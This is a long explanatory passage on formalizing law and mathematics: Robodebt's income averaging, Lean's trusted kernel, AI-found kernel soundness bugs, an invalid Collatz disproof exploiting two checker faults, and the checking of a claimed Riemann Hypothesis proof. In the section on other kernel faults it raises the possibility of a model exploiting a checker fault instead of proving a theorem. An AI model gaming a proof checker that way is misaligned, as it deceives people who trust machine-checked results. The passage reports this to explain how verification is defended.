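Discretion was easier to formalize than the group expected. One clause allows the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, to read "six years" where the Act has "twelve months". The group wrote one rule for the standard case and a second with the extra condition that the Secretary of State has decided to apply it. The program can work out what follows from such a decision but can't determine whether the decision would be right. For clauses about what would have happened "but for" someone's death, the group had to work out what the drafters had meant and then write whole sets of additional rules.

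A lawyer might object that the text of an Act is only part of the law, because judges decide what it means when they apply it. The group largely accepted this. It had deliberately picked an Act without case law. It stressed that it was trying to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. It also suggested that rules of thumb drawn from earlier cases could help with vague terms, although these would not cover every case. This defence is fair, but success with a new Act is little evidence that the method would work on an old one that courts have been interpreting for decades.

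Fariba Sadri, then a student, wrote the translation in two months without expert legal help, and the group tested it on only a limited number of real and imaginary people. The version that ran in December 1983 loaded about 150 of roughly 500 rules. Later sections of the Act repeatedly required changes to the rules for earlier ones. For example, section 47 allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry, so the group had to add a date to "is a parent of". The final rules still contain a known approximation, since they make an abandoned baby a citizen from the day somebody finds it, while the Act implies the day of its birth. Sergot and colleagues compare their rules to mathematical axioms, because one can rigorously prove theorems from axioms but there is no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves. They kept the rules close to the wording of the Act so that people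 could compare the two. Systems that now check text against policy documents depend on the same kind of comparison.

### Robodebt: averaging a year's income

Australia pays social security benefits by the fortnight. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and since July 2010 the income tests have applied to what they earn in each one. From July 2015 to November 2019, software compared these reports with tax records. The records showed a person's total pay for a longer period, often much of a year, and the software divided this total evenly among the fortnights. If the averages didn't match the reports, the government wrote to ask the person for an explanation. If the person didn't reply, or didn't send enough payslips or bank statements, the software used the averages as the person's actual earnings, recalculated the benefit and sent a demand for the difference. Some of the periods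 were years in the past, and many people had great difficulty finding the documents.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the next 13. Her A$26,000 total averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights. Suppose also that an invented benefit rule pays her A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned, but never less than zero.

| Fortnights | Actual earnings | Benefit due, and paid | Averaged earnings | Benefit due on the average | Apparent overpayment |
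|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$100 | –A$100 |
| 14–26 | A$0 | A$600 | A$1,000 | A$100 | A$500 |

The woman reported her income correctly and received exactly what she was due. Yet she appears to have been overpaid A$500 in each fortnight without work, or A$6,500 in all. She also appears to have been underpaid A$1,300 while working, but even if the office subtracted that, it would still demand A$5,200. The errors don't cancel out because a benefit can't fall below zero.

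The argument is valid, but its premise that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight is false. The division and the benefit rule are both correct, and she would owe the money if she had earned that amount each fortnight. Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have casual or irregular jobs.

### What the courts found

Tribunals rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions up to May 2017, but the government neither changed the scheme nor appealed. In November 2019 it conceded a test case. Justice Murphy approved the first settlement of a class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). He declared that a debt decision was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and officials had assumed that the person earned more than reported purely by averaging tax data, without evidence of steady earnings or any other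 support.

The court asked whether the government had evidence for its premise. Without evidence, the decision was invalid even if the amount happened to be right. The declaration therefore does not imply that every averaged figure was false, and when officials recalculated debts from other evidence, they found that some people did owe money.

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, repeats the official totals from 2021: the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government had promised to refund what it had collected, and it paid A$112 million under the first settlement. In June 2026 Beach replaced that settlement with one that provides up to a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement also covers people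 who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt claim contributed to that death.

Government lawyers had already raised the problem with the false premise in late 2014, according to a finding of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) that Beach quotes. They pointed out that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

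### Why checking the steps would not have helped

Under the invented benefit rule, somebody with total earnings of A$26,000 could be due anything from A$2,600, if the money came in evenly, to A$15,000, if it all came in one fortnight. The tax record therefore can't show whether a person with those earnings who received A$7,800 was overpaid. Averaging filled this gap by assuming the money came in evenly, and the software could then calculate an exact debt for everyone. A program that denies Peter's citizenship because his file is blank also fills a gap, by assuming that the file contains everything relevant.

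A proof checker would accept both results, because "Peter is not a citizen" follows from the completed database and the debt follows from the averaged income. ONCOCIN's search for missing rules would not have found the fault in Robodebt either, because the rule gave an answer for every possible income. Someone has to check whether anything is missing from the file or the rules to find the fault in the nationality case. In Robodebt, someone had to compare the averages with what people earned in each fortnight. One payslip from a worker with irregular income could have shown the problem, but finding payslips was left to the people who received the letters.

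## Lean: a false disproof of Collatz and a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Robodebt software did its sums correctly but started from a false premise. Mathematicians usually have the opposite worry. Their premises are a short list of public axioms, but they doubt whether every step of a long proof follows. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees would say only that it was 99 per cent sure of the proof, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales decided to have a computer check the proof. Translating it into a form the computer could check took about 20 work-years, as Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

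Language models now do such translations much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long and nobody will read all of it, so confidence in the result depends on the program that checks the proof.

### A statement, a proof term and a kernel

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can use any of them.

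The library's argument about Ann looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem ann_may_borrow
    (rule : ∀ x, Member x → MayBorrow x)
    (h : Member ann) : MayBorrow ann :=
  rule ann h
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if all members may borrow and Ann is a member, then Ann may borrow. The last line is the proof term. Every object in Lean has a type, which is roughly the kind of thing it is. The number 7 has the type "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The lending rule works as a function that takes a person and a proof that this person is a member, and returns a proof that the person may borrow.

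The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks the theorem by working out the type of `rule ann h`. The rule takes a person, here `ann`, and a proof of `Member ann`, here `h`. The result has type `MayBorrow ann`, which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. Nobody can combine the rule with the premise "Dan may borrow" to get a term of type `Member dan`, so the kernel will reject any attempt to infer from them that Dan is a member.

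Hardly anyone writes long terms by hand. The elaborator, a part of Lean much larger than the kernel, expands abbreviations and runs automated searches to produce the complete term, then passes it to the kernel. A mistake in the elaborator may cause Lean to reject a correct proof, but it should not cause Lean to accept an incorrect one. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course page, describes this as untrusted proof search over a tiny trusted base. The kernel checks only the finished term, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a search program or a language model found the proof.

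### What still has to be right

The trusted base of a machine-checked result is everything that must be right for the result to mean what it says. For a theorem in Lean, it has four parts:

- The kernel must apply the inference rules correctly, and the compiler, runtime system and hardware under it must work.
- The axioms must be acceptable. Lean has three standard ones. Two statements that imply each other are equal; one can choose an element from any non-empty type; and if one groups objects by some relation, related objects give the same group. An author can add others, and Lean also treats `sorry`, the word that marks a gap in an unfinished proof, as an axiom. A command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on.
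- The definitions must describe the intended objects.
- The statement must be the one that people meant to prove.

The kernel can't help with the last two. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a small example on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He considers a plausible translation of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement without a proof only has to be well-formed.

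That slip would do little harm, since no proof of the statement would pass. An error that makes a statement easier to prove than intended is more dangerous. *MENTA v6* (2025), a post on a Lean forum, announced in May a formal equivalence with the Riemann Hypothesis, complete and without `sorry`. Within minutes a reader pointed to a comment in the code that described the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis, as a stub, or placeholder for a definition. A theorem about a placeholder establishes nothing about the real function, even if the kernel accepts the proof.

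AI mathematics has since produced similar mismatches in larger numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume that a machine had checked the proof of the conjecture.

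An expert can usually compare two short statements at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A company called Axiom recently announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the 26 exceptional cases, called the "sporadic" groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is a reasonable argument up to a point, because if one group's definition were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But a definition that accidentally admitted too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still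 pass the check.

### The disproof of Collatz

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that starts from any positive whole number. The procedure halves the number if it is even, or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

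On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to the way Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types.

An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. A type is nested if it contains itself inside some other type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The list type takes a parameter, the type of the things in the list. To check a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type without the nesting. Some types have phantom parameters, which none of their members' parts use.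 These disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked them. One could therefore put an expression that broke Lean's typing rules in a phantom parameter and use it to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

Lean's front end, which processes ordinary code, does check these parameters and would have caught the bad expression. Exploiting the fault required a program that bypassed the front end and sent the type directly to the kernel.

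On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported the fault. `False`, Lean's standard example of a statement with no proof, is an inductive type with no way to build a member. Deriving a conclusion from a member of an inductive type requires a case for each way the member could have been built. `False` has no cases, so any conclusion follows from it. This is the explosion that let the library's contradictory records imply that Dan owed a thousand pounds. Kumar's method could have proved the Collatz conjecture just as easily as its negation, so the disproof contained no information about the conjecture.

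Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and released it the same day. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the attack worked even with `comparator`, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

The disproof got past nanoda because of an unrelated fault. Nanoda checked the parameters that Lean's kernel skipped. But when a term extracted one component from a structure, such as the first entry of a pair, the version in question did not verify the name of the structure's type. The disproof hid such an expression where Lean's kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

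De Moura argues that independent checkers still work, because the attack needed two distinct faults, but that users must keep both programs up to date. On his account, the repaired nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is more skeptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He prefers an older design in which only a few protected functions, one for each inference rule, can create theorems. Such a system needs no stored proof terms, and Paulson thinks storing them is why Lean's kernel contains so much complicated machinery.

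Paulson's observation counts against treating two checkers as two independent chances to catch an error, though it doesn't show that a second checker is useless. Someone who wants a false proof accepted can look for a fault in each checker and combine them. Some checkers also share code or designs. Carneiro (2024) introduced lean4lean in *Lean4Lean* as the first complete alternative to Lean 4's own checker, but it had the same fault as the official kernel because it had copied the kernel's treatment of inductive types.

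### Other faults, inside and outside the kernel

People rarely found kernel faults until language models became good at it. In March 2026 people using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Three days before Kumar published his disproof, a release note from Lean (2026) announced a fix for a different kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. This fault was less serious because only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

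A model that has to produce a proof might find it easier to exploit a kernel fault than to prove the theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, calls this concern theoretical so far and says he has not yet seen an AI agent try it unless someone explicitly asked it to.

A program's trusted base also includes everything around the part proved correct. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes how Claude was asked to look for faults in the code without being told that it was verified. Claude used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs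 to see whether it fails.

After more than 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two faults outside what the agents had proved:

1. To store n bytes, Lean's runtime system reserves n + 24. A computer that stores numbers in 64 bits starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may read far more data into them. A ZIP file of 156 bytes that claims an enormous size was enough to trigger this, and the fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
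2. The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives believes whatever size the file claims, so it can run out of memory and crash. The agents had proved no theorems about this part.

The theorem is also weaker than "verified compression" suggests. A program that returned its input unchanged during both compression and decompression would satisfy it, because the original data would still come back. Showing that the program makes files smaller would require another theorem or a measurement.

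The security company Trail of Bits later found a bug in how Lean's runtime cuts up strings. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a very short, meaningless proof of the theorem as correct. The user would have seen the same tick marks as for a real proof, although the kernel's rules were not at fault.

### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

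Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers and testing them more thoroughly. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test site, tests whether each checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones. Breitner counted 36 checkers there in December 2026. But tests find only the faults they happen to trigger, so Breitner wanted a checker that was proved never to accept a false theorem.

He began in July 2026, and the result was con-leche. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is an interpretation that makes everything in the collection true. No interpretation makes `False` true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

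The proof covers con-leche's checking method, but not the Lean compiler and runtime used to build and run the program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. Rust's compiler and runtime are unlikely to have exactly the same fault as Lean's.

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, even though con-leche exists because people worried about that kernel. Despite this apparent circularity, a bad proof would get through only if the official kernel had wrongly accepted a theorem about con-leche, con-leche had a fault, and the bad proof exploited that fault. This combination is much less likely than a single fault in one kernel.

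### What "Lean is consistent" rests on

Even a perfect kernel could not make Lean's proofs trustworthy if Lean's rules led to a contradiction. Lean uses a type theory, a foundation for mathematics that is an alternative to the more familiar set theory. Hales refers mathematicians to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates in both directions between set theory and a type theory similar to Lean's. The translation into set theory would turn any contradiction in the type theory into a contradiction in set theory.

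That second translation needs both ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and axioms stating that inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones using the operations of ZFC. They are necessary because type theories like Lean's arrange types in an endless series of levels, called universes, and each level needs a set big enough to represent everything in it.

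Lean's rules are thus proved free of contradiction only on the assumption that ZFC with these large cardinals is too. con-leche's correctness proof relies on the same kind of assumption. Nobody can remove the assumption by proving Lean's consistency in Lean, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians are untroubled by the assumption because decades of work with these axioms have produced no contradiction, though this is empirical evidence and not a proof.

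### The Riemann Hypothesis: checking the statement

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he said a printed version would be far too long for anyone to check. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead.

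The Riemann Hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … . This sum converges when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros control how closely the prime numbers follow their average distribution.

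Mathlib already had a one-line definition of the hypothesis. It requires the real part of a complex number s to be 1/2 whenever three conditions hold:

- ζ(s) = 0.
- s is not equal to −2(n + 1) for any natural number n.
- s is not 1.

The second condition excludes the known zeros at the negative even integers. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the detail that spoiled the translation of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the condition uses "n + 1" to start the list at −2 rather than 0. The third condition prevents Mathlib's value for ζ(1) from affecting the hypothesis. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a Lean function has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one.

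Loeffler and Stoll published this definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), the year before Alpöge and Claude's proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted it to suit their proof. In the same project, Loeffler and Stoll proved Dirichlet's theorem on arithmetic progressions, a classic result about prime numbers. This is some evidence that their definitions behave as number theorists expect, because a badly wrong definition would probably have blocked that proof.

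### The Riemann Hypothesis: checking the proof

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard's post listed four questions to ask about any claim that Lean has checked a theorem: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves exactly that statement, and whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through these questions on 21 November and certified both the formal statement and the proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, endorsed this joint statement.

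Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the most detailed record of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The table follows that record as it stood on the evening of the announcement.

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the code | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Hidden assumptions | List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
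| Altered definitions | Compare the copy of Mathlib with the official one | Identical, byte for byte |
| A different theorem under the same name | Compare the five theorems with a separate file of statements that relies only on Mathlib | All five match |
| Invalid steps | Recheck every file with Lean's kernel and with lean4lean | Both accept every file |
| Invalid steps that these two miss | Check the complete exported proof with nanoda and con-leche | Both accept it |

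The exported proof is a file of about 62 gigabytes that contains the definitions and proof terms as plain data. Checkers read it without running any of Alpöge's code, so a malicious program hidden in that code could not interfere with them. But exporting would not have stopped the Collatz disproof, because its bad expression was part of the proof. Only a checker without the relevant fault can detect that kind of trick, which is why it matters that so many different checkers accepted the exported proof.

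Alpöge's files compiled in Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the string fault that Trail of Bits had found. This does not undermine the checks on the export, because Nanoda is written in Rust and does not use Lean's runtime, while Sutherland's instructions build con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, which came after the repair.

Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computing steps and passed only after Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined to check the proof, rather than rejecting it, because they did not support one of its inductive types. The newer con-leche did support that type. The joint statement lists con-ron and the official kernel among the checkers that have checked the export. Sutherland's own run of the official kernel on the export was still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), though that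 kernel had already accepted every file individually.

Claude helped both to find the proof and to check it. It wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This would be a serious weakness if the verdict depended on Claude's word, but Sutherland published the files and commands, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves and obtained the same export. Nanoda and lean4lean are also older than the proof and have human authors.

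These checks establish that the Riemann Hypothesis, as Mathlib states it, follows from Lean's axioms. For that to be wrong, several different checkers would all have to accept the same invalid step. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero". To conclude that the hypothesis is true, one need only accept that Lean's axioms are consistent, whether or not one believes that inaccessible cardinals exist. If the hypothesis were false, the zeta function would have a zero where the hypothesis rules one out, and a finite calculation of sufficient precision could confirm it. Lean could in principle check that calculation. There would then be Lean proofs of both the hypothesis and its negation, so the axioms would be inconsistent.

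The other four theorems include the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function. Press reports often call this result the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, but mathematicians also use that name for conjectures about much wider families of functions, which the proof does not cover.

### What people do not yet understand

Mathematicians normally accept a proof after following its argument, which they often value more than the theorem because its methods may solve other problems. This proof was accepted before they had fully followed the argument. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He had steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then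 made technical advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported on 2 December that James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, had noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

The kernel's verdict gives little help with this, because it confirms a vast number of small steps without indicating which few contain the new ideas and which are routine or unnecessary. Much of the code seems to be unnecessary. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, a commentary rather than a technical report, mentions versions of 300,000 and 76,000 lines. At 50 lines to a page, the shorter one would fill about 1,500 pages. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had circulated a draft explanation of the methods by 22 November, according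 to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on that date. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and the institute had not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize.

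## Lawrence and Maasch: reasoning defined as exact rule application

Lean's kernel could check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis step by step because people had written down the kernel's inference rules. Claude, which helped find the proof, has no such written rules, so it is hard to say what correct reasoning would mean for its part in the search. *Position: Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026) proposes a definition of correct reasoning that applies to both symbolic and learned systems. Rachel Lawrence of Microsoft Research and Jacqueline Maasch of Cornell Tech presented the paper at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026.

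Lawrence and Maasch complain that AI researchers often claim to measure or improve reasoning without defining it, and treat a high score on test questions as evidence of reasoning. The same score could come from memory or guesswork. Their preprint, subtitled "Beyond Reasoning Zombies", calls a system a "reasoning zombie" if it talks like a reasoner but lacks the internal mechanisms that valid reasoning needs. They think imperfect zombies already exist, but they do not try to settle whether today's language models can reason.

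### Beliefs, evidence and rules

In their definition, a system moves through a series of states. They write its state at step t as Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩, where:

- Bₜ is the system's beliefs: the conclusions it has reached so far, plus any assumptions it started with.
- Eₜ is the evidence that has reached it from outside.
- Rₜ is its current set of rules.

"Rule" has a very broad meaning here. It can be an inference rule, a formula, a law, a policy, or a boundary between categories that a program has learned from data. A local rule updates beliefs, and a meta rule updates the rules themselves:

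- Bₜ₊₁ = rᴸ(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁), where rᴸ is a local rule in Rₜ.
- Rₜ₊₁ = rᴹ(Rₜ, Bₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁), where rᴹ is a meta rule in Rₜ.

A transition from one state to the next is valid if and only if it results from applying a rule in Rₜ to the contents of Sₜ. The system must apply the rule exactly every time. A valid transition is sound if and only if all the premises in the beliefs, rules and evidence are true according to some external evaluation.

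This is not what logicians mean by "valid". A logician asks whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are, however anyone arrived at it. Lawrence and Maasch ask whether the system arrived at it by applying one of its own rules. They call this "process validity", and the two properties can come apart:

| What the system does | Valid argument in the logician's sense? | Process-valid step? |
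|---|---|---|
| Derives "Ann may borrow" from the lending rule and her membership, by modus ponens | yes | yes |
| Derives "Dan is a member" from "if Dan is a member, he may borrow" and "Dan may borrow", because its rule set contains a rule that allows this | no | yes |
| Has the premises about Ann and only modus ponens in its rule set, but guesses "Ann may borrow" | yes | no |

The step about Dan would presumably fail the test of soundness, because an evaluator should count the rule behind it as false. So a fault that logicians find in the step is treated as a fault in the premises. Lawrence and Maasch do not explain how an evaluator should decide whether a rule is true. An inference rule is easy enough to judge, since it is bad if it can lead from truths to a falsehood, but it is much less clear what would make a policy or a learned boundary "true".

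### A deduction and a Bayesian update

Their algorithm runs in rounds until a stopping rule is satisfied. In each round, it takes in any new evidence, selects a local rule and applies it to the beliefs, then selects a meta rule and applies it to the rules. It also records what it did. Because the rules change last, the system cannot use a newly learned rule until the next round.

Suppose the library lets anyone who may borrow also reserve books. The system starts with three beliefs: Ann is a member; if Ann is a member, she may borrow; and if Ann may borrow, she may reserve books. Its local rule is "add everything that one use of modus ponens yields", and it stops when it has determined whether Ann may reserve books.

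| Step | New evidence | Belief added by the local rule | Change made by the meta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Ann may borrow | none |
| 2 | none | Ann may reserve books | none |

Both transitions are process-valid, and they are sound if the three starting beliefs are true. Ordinary deduction is a very restricted case of the definition, in which no new evidence arrives and the rule set never changes.

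A Bayesian update does use new evidence. Suppose that 10 per cent of the books returned to the library are damaged. A scanner flags 90 per cent of the damaged books and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the others. The system's starting belief about a returned book is that it has a 10 per cent chance of being damaged. The evidence in step 1 is that the scanner has flagged it. The local rule is Bayes' rule, which gives

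P(damaged | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3.

The new belief is that the book has a one in three chance of being damaged, and the meta rule again changes nothing. If staff later inspected the flagged books and found that the scanner had become less reliable, a meta rule could replace the 90 and 20 per cent with better figures.

The update is process-valid even if the starting belief is wrong. If only 1 per cent of returned books are damaged, the correct answer is about 4 per cent, so the system has applied Bayes' rule correctly but reached a figure nearly eight times as high as it should be. Lawrence and Maasch say that applying Bayes' rule always gives a valid, though possibly biased, conclusion.

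### Random choices and right answers

The system also has to choose which rule to apply, and Lawrence and Maasch exclude this choice from their test. A system that picks rules at random still reasons validly if it applies each one exactly. So does one that picks rules to mislead, or one that always picks the identity rule and never changes a belief. They quote the philosopher John Broome, who holds that correct reasoning is reasoning that rationality permits rather than requires.

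Like Lawrence and Maasch's definition, Lean's kernel ignores how a proof was found. But Lean's rules preserve truth, so a random search that ends in an accepted proof still establishes a result. Lawrence and Maasch allow any rules. One of their examples is a program that answers "4" to every question. It is process-valid because it applies its one rule rigorously, and its answer is correct when the question is 2 + 2. They accept this and conclude that fitting the definition is not necessarily meaningful in itself.

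Lawrence and Maasch also accept that the correctness of an answer does not show whether a system reasoned, because a system can guess a right answer or reason its way to a wrong one. The Robodebt software's process meets their definition of reasoning as exact rule application. It fails only on soundness, because its premise about fortnightly earnings was false.

### No requirement of completeness

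The definition does not require a system to reach the conclusions that its premises support, or to have enough premises to answer the questions people ask. The invented clinic's five dosing rules, for example, leave out patients with a very low white cell count and no recent radiation. When such a patient arrives, the system selects the identity rule, so its beliefs stay the same and the patient gets no dose. Every transition is still process-valid, and if the five rules are true, every transition is also sound.

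The library computer that had only modus ponens, and so couldn't work out that Cara is not a member, would also pass. Even a system that has only true beliefs and never draws a conclusion meets both standards. Anyone using the definition to decide whether a medical or legal system is fit for use therefore needs a separate check for missing rules and facts, like the one ONCOCIN's developers built.

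### Is a language model's next word a valid step?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every possible next token through a long series of multiplications and other fixed operations, which the computer carries out as programmed. If the rule set is "compute these scores and write the token with the highest score", every step a language model takes is process-valid.

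In their appendix, Lawrence and Maasch discuss a simpler version of this, a model that looks only at the previous word and counts how often each word followed it in the training text. If "may" occurs 100 times and "borrow" follows it 80 times, the model estimates the probability of "borrow" after "may" as 80/100. The rules are the formulas for the estimate, the assumption that only the previous word matters, and the instruction to choose the most probable word. Given "Ben may", the model will write "borrow", although it has no information about Ben.

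Lawrence and Maasch call this process valid and say that its validity doesn't determine whether the text is true. They describe language models as a more complex case of the same process, so a valid process can produce a model's false statements. In their view, the question is whether the rule is sound for the intended use, and someone who needs factual text would have to add constraints to the rule set.

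That is consistent, but it weakens the idea of a reasoning zombie. Every ordinary program follows its own instructions, so none is a zombie if those instructions are the rule set. A language model can only be a zombie relative to other rules, such as those of logic or arithmetic. Suppose a model usually infers "Ann may borrow" from "all members may borrow" and "Ann is a member", but sometimes fails when the names are unusual. It is valid as a next-token predictor but invalid as a user of modus ponens.

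Lawrence and Maasch's definition doesn't determine which rule set to use, but their checklist for researchers narrows the choice. They ask researchers to state the rules, to say whether each new belief provably comes from applying a rule exactly, and to show that the system does something useful "beyond standard ML inference". Naming a model's next-token function as the rule would not satisfy the last item. Researchers should also name the rules before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a rule that fits whatever the system did.

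After the researcher names modus ponens, someone still has to check whether the model always applies it. One failed test shows that it doesn't, but no number of passed tests can show that it does. In their conference talk, *What is AI reasoning?* (2026), Lawrence and Maasch quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. They also argue that reading the model's written reasoning can't settle the question, because it may not match how the model reached its answer.

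### Does the process matter if the answers are right?

Many people who build these systems think accuracy across enough cases is what counts. Lawrence and Maasch list this among the objections to their view. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who finds it "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do". He wants models that solve important problems and speed up research.

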